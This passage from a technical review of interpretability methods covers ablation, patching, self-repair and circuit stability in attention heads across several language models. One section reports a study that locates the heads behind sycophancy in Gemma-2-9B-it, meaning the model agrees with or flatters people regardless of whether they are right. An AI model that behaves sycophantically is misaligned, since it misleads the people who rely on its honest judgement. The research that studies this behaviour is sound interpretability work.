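| Greater-than | The last two digits of the first year | −69 (0.0) | −1 (0.0) | −5 (0.0) |
| Successor | The latest item | −38 (−21.0) | −81 (−57.5) | −2 (−21.3) |
| Variable binding | The right city | +37 (−7.6) | −27 (+6.0) | −9 (about −6) |

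Xu generally requires a drop of at least ten points, and at least three times the drop from random heads, before calling a group a cause. Five of the 15 groups meet both conditions. Ablating three more had little effect on accuracy but clearly reduced the model's preference for the right answer. In OLMoE, ablating the heads that attend to the repeated name left IOI accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. In the greater-than task, ablating the chosen heads lowered the corresponding margin by 1.98 in OLMo and 2.33 in OLMoE. Counting only drops in accuracy therefore understates how often the chosen heads mattered.

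The successor results show why a comparison with random heads is needed. Ablating the five chosen heads in OLMo lowered performance by 81 points, but all five were in layer 0, the first layer, and ablating random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average. In Pythia, the effect of ablating random sets ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of one. With so much variation, the comparison cannot establish that the chosen heads are special.

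In the variable-binding test on Pythia, selecting heads by their attention pattern picked out heads that harm the task. Ablating the five chosen heads raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and ablating any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 points. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever it is, and only secondarily to the city. When Xu excluded heads of this type and took the next five, ablating them lowered accuracy by 16 points, so the pattern could also identify useful heads.

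The same correction failed in the other models. All five of OLMo's chosen heads also attend mainly to the first token, but three help with the task, one harms it and one does nothing. Excluding them left a group with almost no effect. Xu concludes that researchers should ablate each head in a group individually, because neither a head's attention pattern nor the group's total effect shows whether that head helps.

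Xu also tested previous-token heads, a general class that attends to the token just before the current one. Ablating them cut Pythia's IOI accuracy by 82 points, more than any group in the table, but raised OLMo's by 6 and OLMoE's by 26. Ablation therefore hurt IOI performance most when it removed the previous-token heads in Pythia, the heads attending to the repeated name in OLMo, and those attending to the right name in OLMoE. OLMoE's accuracy is a crude measure here because the model's top prediction is often a word other than the two names, even though it ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.6% of prompts.

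Previous-token heads had the largest effect on accuracy in three of OLMoE's four tasks, with drops of 6 points in greater-than, 58 in successor and 38 in variable binding. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models of this size may generally rely on previous-token heads for such tasks. One model is little evidence for that, and the greater-than result depends on the metric, since the task-specific heads accounted for a slightly larger drop in the margin than the previous-token heads did. Xu also writes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same main cause at a comparable strength. Variable binding looks like an exception, because previous-token heads were the main cause in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32 and 38 points.

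These experiments are a partial sweep, because Xu scored the attention of every head but did not ablate every head. Heads with stronger effects may therefore lie outside the groups Xu chose. This is a real possibility for the greater-than task in OLMo, where none of the tested groups changed accuracy by more than a point. The prompts may also be unusual, since GPT-2 small preferred the right name in only 57% of the IOI prompts, far fewer than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Xu left that model out of the comparison for this reason.

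Pinier and colleagues found a similar gap between attention and effect in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They defined "novelty heads" as those that attend to the item occurring only once in a pattern, like "risk" in the example above. That item is often the right answer. They ranked all heads by how well they fit this description and set growing numbers of them to zero. Removing 30% of heads in this order left accuracy on average 14 points higher than removing the same number at random.

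Removing heads in the order given by attribution patching had the opposite result. With 12.5% of heads removed, accuracy was 43 points lower than after random removal. These influential heads also tended to attend to the unique item when it was the answer, so what they attended to did not distinguish them from the novelty heads. The random heads matched the others in number but not in layer, which may explain part of the differences. Attention to repeated items was more informative, since removing the heads that showed it lowered accuracy by up to 11 points more than random removal did.

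### Heads that attention scores miss

The opposite error is to overlook a head because its attention looks ordinary. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) looked for the heads behind sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people whether or not they are right. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, an open chat model from Google, 948 descriptions of situations with social pressure. They told the model to play someone who agrees out of warmth, someone who flatters to gain approval, someone who fears conflict, or a neutral person.

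For each head, they calculated six scores, such as how widely its attention spreads and how much of it goes to the description of the character. They also ablated each head and measured the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. Head 30.7 (L30H7 in the paper) was not unusual on any of the six scores, but it stood out in the ablations. Removing it disturbed the warm character's answers 2.34 times as much as it disturbed those of the other two sycophantic characters on average.

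The attention scores were also misleading. Head 26.12 changed its attention more than any other head when the model played a sycophantic character, but ablating it made almost no difference. Jain and colleagues had also expected head 30.13 to support the fearful character and head 30.15 the flattering one, but ablating either had practically no effect.

The description of head 30.7 as the most sycophancy-specific head is less secure. It rests on the finding that setting the head's output to zero had 13 to 23 times the effect of replacing it with an average. A high ratio means that the average output is a good substitute, which suggests that the model relies on something the head supplies on most prompts. It is not evidence that the head carries information about sycophancy. Individual heads also had small effects. Ablating ten top heads together had only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of removing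 a whole layer's output.

Jain and colleagues tested all 96 heads in six of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, taking every fourth layer from 14 to 34. The model has 672 heads, so they left out six in every seven. Attention scores miss head 30.7, but nobody knows how it ranks in the whole model.

Retrieval heads, which find information in a long text, raise the same problem. Researchers identify them by hiding a short passage in a lot of unrelated text and asking the model about it. In 2025, Wu and colleagues looked for heads that attend most strongly to a token in the hidden passage that is identical to the one the model is producing. This works when the model copies its answer from the passage, but *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that it fails when the model has to infer the answer. In its example, the model reads from the words "Eiffel Tower"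 to produce the name "Yuki", so the head attends to a different token from the one the model produces.

The paper's alternative, called LOCOS, scores what a head writes as well as where it attends:

φ = u · (α W v).

Here α is the attention weight on a token in the text and v is that token's value vector. The matrix W converts v into the head's contribution to the residual stream, and u is the direction in the stream that raises the logit of the token being produced. In the example, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so its φ is about zero. An attention score would select this head, whereas LOCOS selects one that raises the logit of "Yuki".

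LOCOS still produces a shortlist, because φ measures only a head's direct contribution to the logits, not its effects through later components. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by influencing the name mover heads, so such a score would probably rank them low. Ablating a head captures both kinds of effect.

### A sweep in which no head dominates

A full sweep can also show that no short list of important heads exists. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a name and a description, and the model computes a score at a marker token in front of each option. They moved every name to a different option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name instead of the one with the right description. Their fine-tuned version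 chose the option with the right name on 58.8% of 951 questions.

They then ablated each of the model's 448 heads on 80 of these questions, using the head's mean output as the baseline. The largest change from a single head was 8.8 percentage points, or seven questions. Before the experiment, they had predicted that the ten most important heads would account for at least half of the summed effect, but these heads accounted for 29%. They had also predicted that ablating these ten would lower the rate of following the name by at least 20 points on sets of options not used for the ranking, but the rate fell by only eight points.

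The table shows the results as more heads were ablated. "Follows name" is measured on the new sets of options with the names moved, and "accuracy" on all the questions with the names in their original places.

| Heads ablated | Follows name: top-ranked heads | Follows name: random heads | Accuracy: top-ranked heads | Accuracy: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
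| 1 | 70.6% | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| 40 | 40.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| 80 | 29.4% | 66.8% | 41.9% | 85.2% |

The top-ranked heads matter more than random ones even on new sets of options, so the ranking is informative. But it takes dozens of these heads to remove much of the behaviour, and by then the model also fails many ordinary questions.

Khan and colleagues found a narrower intervention far more effective. In layers 14 to 17, they blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name and left everything else in the heads intact. On a sample of 320 questions, this reduced how often the model followed the name from 66.9% to 16.2%, while its accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%. The behaviour can therefore be located in particular layers and connections, even though no single head is responsible for it.

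Attention from markers to names was a better predictor of which layers mattered than of which heads did. Across 13 overlapping groups of four layers, the amount of this attention had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking it. Across the 448 heads, its rank correlation with the effect of ablation was 0.01, so a shortlist of the heads that attend most to the names would have been no better than a random one.

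A shortlist by layer could have failed too. Khan and colleagues expected the model to read the names in layers 0 to 7, but blocking the connections there changed the result by at most 0.6 points. If they had searched only those layers, they would have concluded that these connections do not matter.

### The same top heads after further training

In other cases, full sweeps return a small and stable set of heads. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied what a model does when a text contradicts its memory. An example is "The capital of France is Lyon. The capital of France is", which the model can complete with "Lyon" or "Paris". They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and trained separate copies with three kinds of method:

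- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning.

Ablating each of the 336 heads in the original model and, separately, in the trained copies examined showed that every copy shared at least seven of its eight most important heads with the original. Two random sets of eight would share 0.2 heads on average. In the 3-billion-parameter version, which has 576 heads, the top eight were the same in every copy tested. In the 7-billion-parameter version, which has 784 heads, the original and the DPO copy shared seven of the top eight.

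The DPO results are the most informative because DPO changed the behaviour greatly. On questions like those used in training, the smallest model followed the text in 58.6% of cases before DPO and 96.4% after, counting only answers that matched either the text or the model's memory. The GRPO copies also kept all eight heads, but their behaviour hardly changed, so there was little reason to expect different heads.

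Some heads could appear in every list because removing them damages the model in general. Gupta and Gupta checked for this with a fact-recall task, and its top eight heads included none of the eight found for conflicting texts. Ablating the conflicting-text heads lowered the logit difference by 6.76 on conflicting texts and 0.35 on recall. Ablating the recall heads was less selective, lowering it by 6.79 on recall and 1.90 on conflicting texts.

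A shortlist of the ten strongest induction heads, an obvious guess for a task that involves copying from the prompt, would have missed seven of these eight heads. The two most important heads ranked 188th and 333rd out of 336 by induction score.

Gupta and Gupta also scored components by how much each one writes, at one chosen layer, along a direction associated with following the text. In four models, the components selected this way included none of the top eight heads from the full sweep. Removing the selected components reduced the signal along that direction by 0.174, well within the range for random sets of components, which averaged 0.141. Removing the eight heads from the full sweep reduced it by 0.638, more than removing any of 100 random sets did.

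Khan and colleagues found less stability in Laya. Across all 448 heads, the rank correlation between effects in the released model and in their fine-tuned version was 0.51. It was close to zero for versions trained to ignore the names, though these had little name-following left to measure. A correlation over every head is also a stricter test than an overlap among the top eight, as the Llama-3.1-70B results illustrate.

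Gupta and Gupta's findings are compatible with Xu's because the two studies made different comparisons. Gupta and Gupta compared copies that started from the same weights, while Xu compared models that different groups had trained from scratch. A list of important heads from one model can still apply after that model is fine-tuned, yet be useless for a separately trained model.

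## Testing components in pairs and groups

Even a sweep of every head can give a misleading list if it tests each head alone, because a head's effect depends on which other heads are working. Two invented circuits show how large the error can be.

### Two toy circuits

Suppose two heads, A and B, determine the logit difference, which is 3 when the behaviour works and 0 when it fails. Either head is enough to produce the behaviour in an OR circuit, but both are necessary in an AND circuit.

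| Test | OR circuit | AND circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A or B alone | Loss of 0 | Loss of 3 |
| Corrupt both | Loss of 3 | Loss of 3 |
| Restore A or B alone | Gain of 3 | Gain of 0 |
| Restore both | Gain of 3 | Gain of 3 |

Corrupting one head at a time therefore misses the OR circuit, and restoring one at a time misses the AND circuit. The single-head effects add up to 0 or 6, but the joint effect is always 3.

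*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this for circuits built from AND gates, OR gates and "ADDER" gates, which sum their inputs. Corrupting components recovers the AND and ADDER gates completely but not the OR gates. Restoring components recovers the OR and ADDER gates but not the AND gates. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains only one input from each OR gate, so a circuit can have a high faithfulness score without including all the alternatives.

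Components that work in sequence can also form an AND circuit. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. Corrupting either component breaks the behaviour. Restoring the head alone does not bring it back, but restoring the neuron alone does, because the neuron's saved activation already reflects what the head supplied. A late component can therefore look sufficient even though it depends on earlier ones.

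Corrupting and restoring components one at a time can still miss some of them. Suppose a behaviour needs head A and at least one of B and C, and the three work in parallel. Corrupting B alone changes nothing because C still works, and restoring B alone changes nothing because A is still corrupted. The same is true of C, so only a test of pairs finds either head. If three heads are interchangeable, even corrupting any two of them has no effect.

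### The number of combinations

Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs takes about 10 million runs, which is feasible for such a small model. Llama-3.1-70B has 13.1 million pairs of heads, so 200 prompt pairs would take 2.6 billion runs. Testing every possible group of heads is infeasible even in GPT-2 small, whose heads form 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, subsets. At a billion subsets a second, this would take about 7 × 10^26 years. Researchers therefore test every combination of a few chosen heads, or just one chosen group.

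### Synergy and redundancy among ten IOI heads

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* took the first approach. It covers ten heads from the IOI circuit in all 1,024 combinations, using mean ablation and five samples of 30 prompts. Let D(C) be the logit difference when the heads in set C work normally and the rest of the ten are ablated. For two heads i and j outside C, the interaction is

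Δ = D(C with i and j) − D(C with i) − D(C with j) + D(C).

Δ is the gain from adding both heads to a set C minus the sum of the gains from adding each alone. With C empty, Δ is +3 in the toy AND circuit and −3 in the toy OR circuit. For each of the 45 pairs, C can be any of the 256 subsets of the other eight heads. The pair's synergy is the largest positive Δ over those subsets, and its redundancy is the size of the most negative Δ. A pair can have both, since two heads may complement each other with one choice of C and substitute for each other with another.

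A second analysis covered 26 heads, 23 of them from Wang and colleagues' circuit. The table gives the average synergy and redundancy for four kinds of pair.

| Kind of pair | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
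| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |

The first two rows fit the known circuit. S-inhibition heads use the signal from the induction heads, so the two kinds need each other, while duplicate token heads and induction heads both signal that a name has occurred before. For pairs within a class, the paper's ten-head figures show more synergy than redundancy in both classes, although its text describes these pairs as mainly redundant. With 26 heads, redundancy is slightly higher than synergy. Whether two heads of the same class appear synergistic or redundant therefore depends on which other heads the experiment includes.

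Heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 are reported to matter in pairs but to be "nearly invisible" alone. This finding depends on the single-head test, which restores one head while the other nine remain ablated. The test gave −0.052 for head 9.9, −0.020 for head 4.11 and −0.235 for head 10.0. The value for head 10.0 is not especially small, and it has the wrong sign for a name mover. In their most favourable combinations, the three heads added 0.534, 0.441 and 0.783. Those combinations may include more than two heads, so the figures are evidence that the heads cooperate in groups, but not specifically in pairs. Each figure is also the largest of many noisy measurements, so luck inflates it.

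When Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored heads one at a time, head 9.9 had the largest effect of all 144. This is compatible with the result of the ten-head experiment because they used the head's output from an undamaged run. In the ten-head experiment, the head computed its output while the S-inhibition heads that normally steer it were ablated.

Single-head scores changed considerably when the analysis grew from ten heads to 26. Head 8.6's score fell from 0.467 to 0.017, although the head added 2.585 in its best combination. Head 9.6's score went from +0.153 to −0.299. The negative name mover 10.7 added 1.052 when it was the only one of the 26 working, but its contribution ranged from −2.016 to +1.782 depending on the other heads. This change of sign agrees with the three-connection circuit Chen and colleagues found, in which head 10.7 favoured the right name.

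### Groups of heads in other models

A data scientist reported a stronger case of synergy in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small open model. The prompt lists four fruits and then repeats three of them, and the model has to name the missing one. The corrupted prompt changes one of the repeated fruits, so that the answer is "Orange" instead of "Mango". Restoring either head 12.4 or head 12.9 alone recovered 17.2% of the gap between the two runs. Restoring both recovered 74.8%, more than twice the sum, and restoring all 16 heads in the layer recovered 79.9%. But ablating all 16 on the clean prompt left 92.6% of the original logit difference, so other parts of the model can do the same job. The two heads resemble an AND circuit that is one branch of an OR circuit.

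These figures come from a single pair of prompts, with no other pair of heads for comparison. The two heads are in the same layer and work in parallel, so their contributions must combine later in the model, rather than one head's output feeding the other as the data scientist suggested.

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, tested a chosen group of heads in Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Bektursun took six of its layers, which together have 192 heads, left their weights unchanged and trained a small interface around them for four tasks on strings of bits. The tasks included copying, binary addition and associative recall (looking up the item paired with a given one). Four heads stood out both in single-head ablations on these tasks and in a measure of how strongly heads attend to matching words in English text. The table shows the share of bits the model got wrong when only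 certain heads were working, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Heads left working | Associative recall | Other three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All 192 | 0.05 | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| All except the four named heads | 0.07 | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| Only the four named heads | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Only four random heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The four named heads did no better by themselves than four random ones, which rules out the claim that they are sufficient. They may still be important, because almost any four heads would probably fail without the other 188. Removing only the named heads lowered the model's performance at least three-quarters of the way to chance on three tasks. Bektursun did not remove four random heads for comparison, so some of this drop may not be specific to the named ones.

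Removing all four heads raised the error on associative recall by only 0.02, whereas removing head 27.2 alone had raised it by 0.097 in an earlier test. Bektursun suggests that retrained versions of the interface rely on different heads.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found a clear case of redundancy. They trained a two-layer transformer to label an image by finding the matching image earlier in the sequence. The second layer had eight heads, and the full model was right 99.99% of the time. Ablating the strongest head, head 3, lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, and ablating any one of the other seven made almost no difference. When they ablated all the second-layer heads except one, head 3 reached 98% and several others also did well. Heads that attended more strongly to the right label tended to be more accurate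 alone. Singh and colleagues therefore caution against relying only on ablations that remove one head at a time.

### Searching for backups after a removal

Researchers who already know some important heads can search for their backups without testing every pair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents a method with three steps:

1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and measure how far the output moves.
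2. Ablate the known heads, then ablate each candidate as well and measure the further change.
3. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

Removing the known heads before testing the others takes about twice as many runs as a single-head sweep. In the IOI test, the known heads were the three name movers and the targets were the eight backup name movers. Single-head ablation ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Removing the name movers first raised this to 94%. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, so the method depends on removing the right heads.

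The top eight heads on the list also provided much of the compensation. With the name movers removed, holding these eight at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Doing the same with random sets of eight lowered it by 0.27 on average, though the results varied widely.

The 94% partly measures agreement between similar methods, because Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by removing the name movers and looking for changes. In a broader test on 12 groups of removed heads, the ranking's correlation with a separate measure of each head's compensation averaged only 0.12, though it was positive for 11 of the groups.

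### Self-repair

The backup name movers were the first known example of self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated an entire attention layer in DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B on factual prompts, later layers made up for much of the effect of the ablation. They called this form of self-repair the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The 70% estimate of compensation that Heimersheim and Nanda cite comes from this work.

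Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text. They ablated individual heads in models from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B by inserting each head's output from unrelated text. Their measure starts from a head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

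If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly. For a single head, compensation could be almost absent on one token and larger than the original effect on another, where ablating the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the result of ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no fixed percentage describes self-repair and that a single mechanism is unlikely to explain it.

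They identified two contributing mechanisms. One is the normalisation step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation, then without any response from later components

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

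Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S is 2% larger than S′. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. The other mechanism involves a small number of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes and cancel less when the head is removed. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

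In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured each source of compensation in the IOI task. In GPT-2 XL, they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name. Compensation amounted to 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppressed it less, 0.51 from all other heads and MLP blocks, and most of the rest from normalisation.

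The researchers also ablated retrieval heads that contributed about 0.8 logits in six Pythia models. "Responses prevented" means that they held the suppressing heads and the main backup heads at their normal outputs.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss, normal responses | Loss, responses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

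In the smaller model, an ordinary ablation would make these heads look useless or even slightly harmful, but preventing the compensation reverses that conclusion. In the larger model, compensation only weakens the measured effect. The three smallest models all compensated fully, while the three largest still lost between 0.48 and 0.58. If this holds for other tasks, ablation is most likely to miss important heads in the small models that researchers study most.

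### Compensation as a fixed opposition

The suppressing heads were already lowering the correct name's logit before any ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation in general works this way. On their account, ablation reduces a signal that other components already respond to, rather than triggering a repair process, and those components keep responding by the same rule.

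To test this, they varied the signal gradually. They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They set the core's activation to a value v and expressed it as a dose:

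λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two statements and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the original. A dose of +1 leaves the core unchanged, 0 removes its information about the verdict, and −1 gives it the partner's activation.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4 and Δ is −4. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which pushes the verdict further towards "false" than the false statement does. The dose from a standard ablation therefore varies between prompts, and the researcher does not choose it. In the IOI task, replacing head 9.6 with its mean gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. This variation could explain some of the noise Rushing and Nanda found.

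At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other units contributed to the right verdict. Most were neurons or parts of attention heads. They propose that a unit's contribution follows

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is its contribution at dose 0 and γ is a fixed slope. They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, own is −0.33 on true statements and γ is −0.73. Its fitted contribution is −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core carries no information, and +0.40 when the core's signal is reversed. An ablation study would see this neuron "compensate", although its slope never changes. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead stay flat until the signal had dropped to some level and then rise.

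Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope significantly different from zero at a false discovery rate of 5%. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not apply more widely, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

To test whether the response is a straight line, which a non-zero slope alone does not show, the researchers fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines were typically off by 9% of a unit's range and explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But a quadratic curve through the same three points had less than a sixth of the line's squared error, with errors weighted by the precision of the measurements. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a sudden switch, but it does not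 favour a straight line over other smooth curves. At doses below −1, the response levels off and the law fails.

The IOI test used heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and ten heads in the two layers above them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights:

- Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89.
- Five backup name movers had slopes from −0.02 to −0.13.
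- Head 10.0, the remaining name mover, had a slope of −0.05.

Two of the other three heads had slopes too close to zero to detect. The third, 11.10, receives much of the core's signal through head 10.7. Its response was curved, but became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7.

"Counterweight" and "backup" partly describe the same behaviour, since a negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the core's signal weakens. The head doesn't have to work against the right answer in the intact model. The disagreement is over whether the response exists before the ablation, and the results from gradual doses support the view that it does.

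The IOI result depends on some choices in the analysis. All ten heads pass if the reference is defined differently. Without the measurements at dose +1, two of the ten no longer pass and head 8.10 now passes, although it lies below the core and cannot receive its signal. The main experiments cover only true-or-false questions with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues did not test the law on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found that the same head could be repaired on one token and not on the next.

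## Repeating the search on new prompts, pairings and training runs

The simplest way to check whether a list of components holds for other prompts is to repeat the search on those prompts and compare the lists.

### Redrawing the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran this check on circuits made up of connections between components. They used GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and its chat version, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun. Each search had three steps:

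1. Estimate the effect of every connection on each prompt. The default method was EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input.
2. Average each connection's estimates over all prompts.
3. Select a small set of connections with large averages.

The search was repeated on 100 bootstrap datasets. Each has as many prompts as the original dataset, drawn from it at random with replacement, so it repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals. The search was also run on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

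| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not tested |
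| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not tested |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

If two circuits have 20 connections each, an index of 0.56 means they share about 14 of them, and an index of 0.8 means they share about 18. The perfect scores for GPT-2 small come from a circuit with a single connection. The agreement prompts were too simple to paraphrase, so the last column averages fewer results. For the five combinations that had all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

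Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in wording. But circuits were much more stable across new datasets than across bootstrap datasets, which is odd because two bootstrap datasets should differ about as much as two new samples of the same size. The circuits from the new datasets also matched the full model far more often. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, their answers differed from the full model's on 15% of prompts, compared with 66% in the bootstrap test. The original and new datasets therefore probably differ in size or content, and resampling alone may not explain the low stability in the bootstrap test. In four of the eight combinations, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on about two-thirds of prompts or more, so they were poor explanations regardless of their stability.

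To find out how much of the variation came from the gradient estimates, the researchers calculated the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of the exact effects across prompts was often close to half their mean, while that of the gradient estimates often exceeded their mean. Part of the variation therefore reflects real differences in how much a connection matters from prompt to prompt.

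An average effect can be measured fairly precisely even when the standard deviation is half the mean, since 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to 5% of the mean. Selecting connections is more sensitive to error. If the 20th- and 21st-ranked connections have almost the same average score, a tiny error can change which one is included in the circuit.

Changing the settings of the search had even larger effects than redrawing the prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one greater-than circuit had 10 connections and shared only three with a reference circuit of 28, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. The index could not have exceeded 0.36 because the circuits differ in size. Despite the small overlap, the two circuits were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts. On IOI, a circuit of nine connections shared one with a reference circuit of six.

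The searches still found circuits within a small part of the model. When Méloux and colleagues varied the data and several settings together for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections in total. The circuits differed in which of these connections they included, but four connections appeared in more than 80% of them, and the most common, from MLP block 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%.

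Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets is above 0.8. Only the circuit with a single connection meets this standard. The threshold is very strict for small circuits. Replacing one connection in a circuit of eight lowers the index to 7/9, or 0.78, and the IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between three and 12 connections. The index also counts every connection equally, so losing the most important one lowers it no more than losing the least important. The researchers acknowledge that a weighted index might reveal a stable core.

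### Changing the donor prompts

Activation patching also requires choosing a donor for each prompt, meaning another prompt that supplies the activation. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) drew donors at random from a pool, so a different random seed paired the same prompts with different donors.

Mazaheri tested 42 components of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers, on a task in which the model had to track objects as they swapped places. The components included single heads, whole attention blocks, MLP blocks and the residual stream at several layers. Mazaheri measured how far patching each component raised the donor's value in a readout of the residual stream, which ranks the words the stream is pushing the model towards. Mazaheri repeated the sweep with four donor pairings and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to each at a false discovery rate of 5%.

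The four pairings gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components, but only 14 were significant in all four. Using a single pairing would have produced a list 7% to 64% longer than those 14. Another 12 components were significant in some pairings but not others, and ten of these were single heads in layer 39. Results for whole blocks and the residual stream were stable. Two other ways of scoring the readout gave 13 and 18 components that were significant in all four pairings.

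Failing the test in one pairing is weak evidence that a head has no effect. If a test detects a real effect 80% of the time and the four results are independent, the effect will pass all four tests only 41% of the time. Head 39.17, for example, had a positive estimated effect in all four pairings, ranging from 0.0012 to 0.0036, but the effect is so small that it was significant in only two.

Mazaheri found a clearer reversal in a second task. The prompt contained a passage and a table that assigned a letter to each of four languages, and the model had to give the letter for the passage's language. Copying the residual stream from a donor in another language could make the model give the letter for the donor's language instead. The results table shows how much more often the model gave this letter than it gave the other wrong letters on average, in percentage points.

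| Patched layer | Pairing 1 | Pairing 2 | Pairing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| 39 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| 42 | 36.7 | 32.0 | 37.7 |
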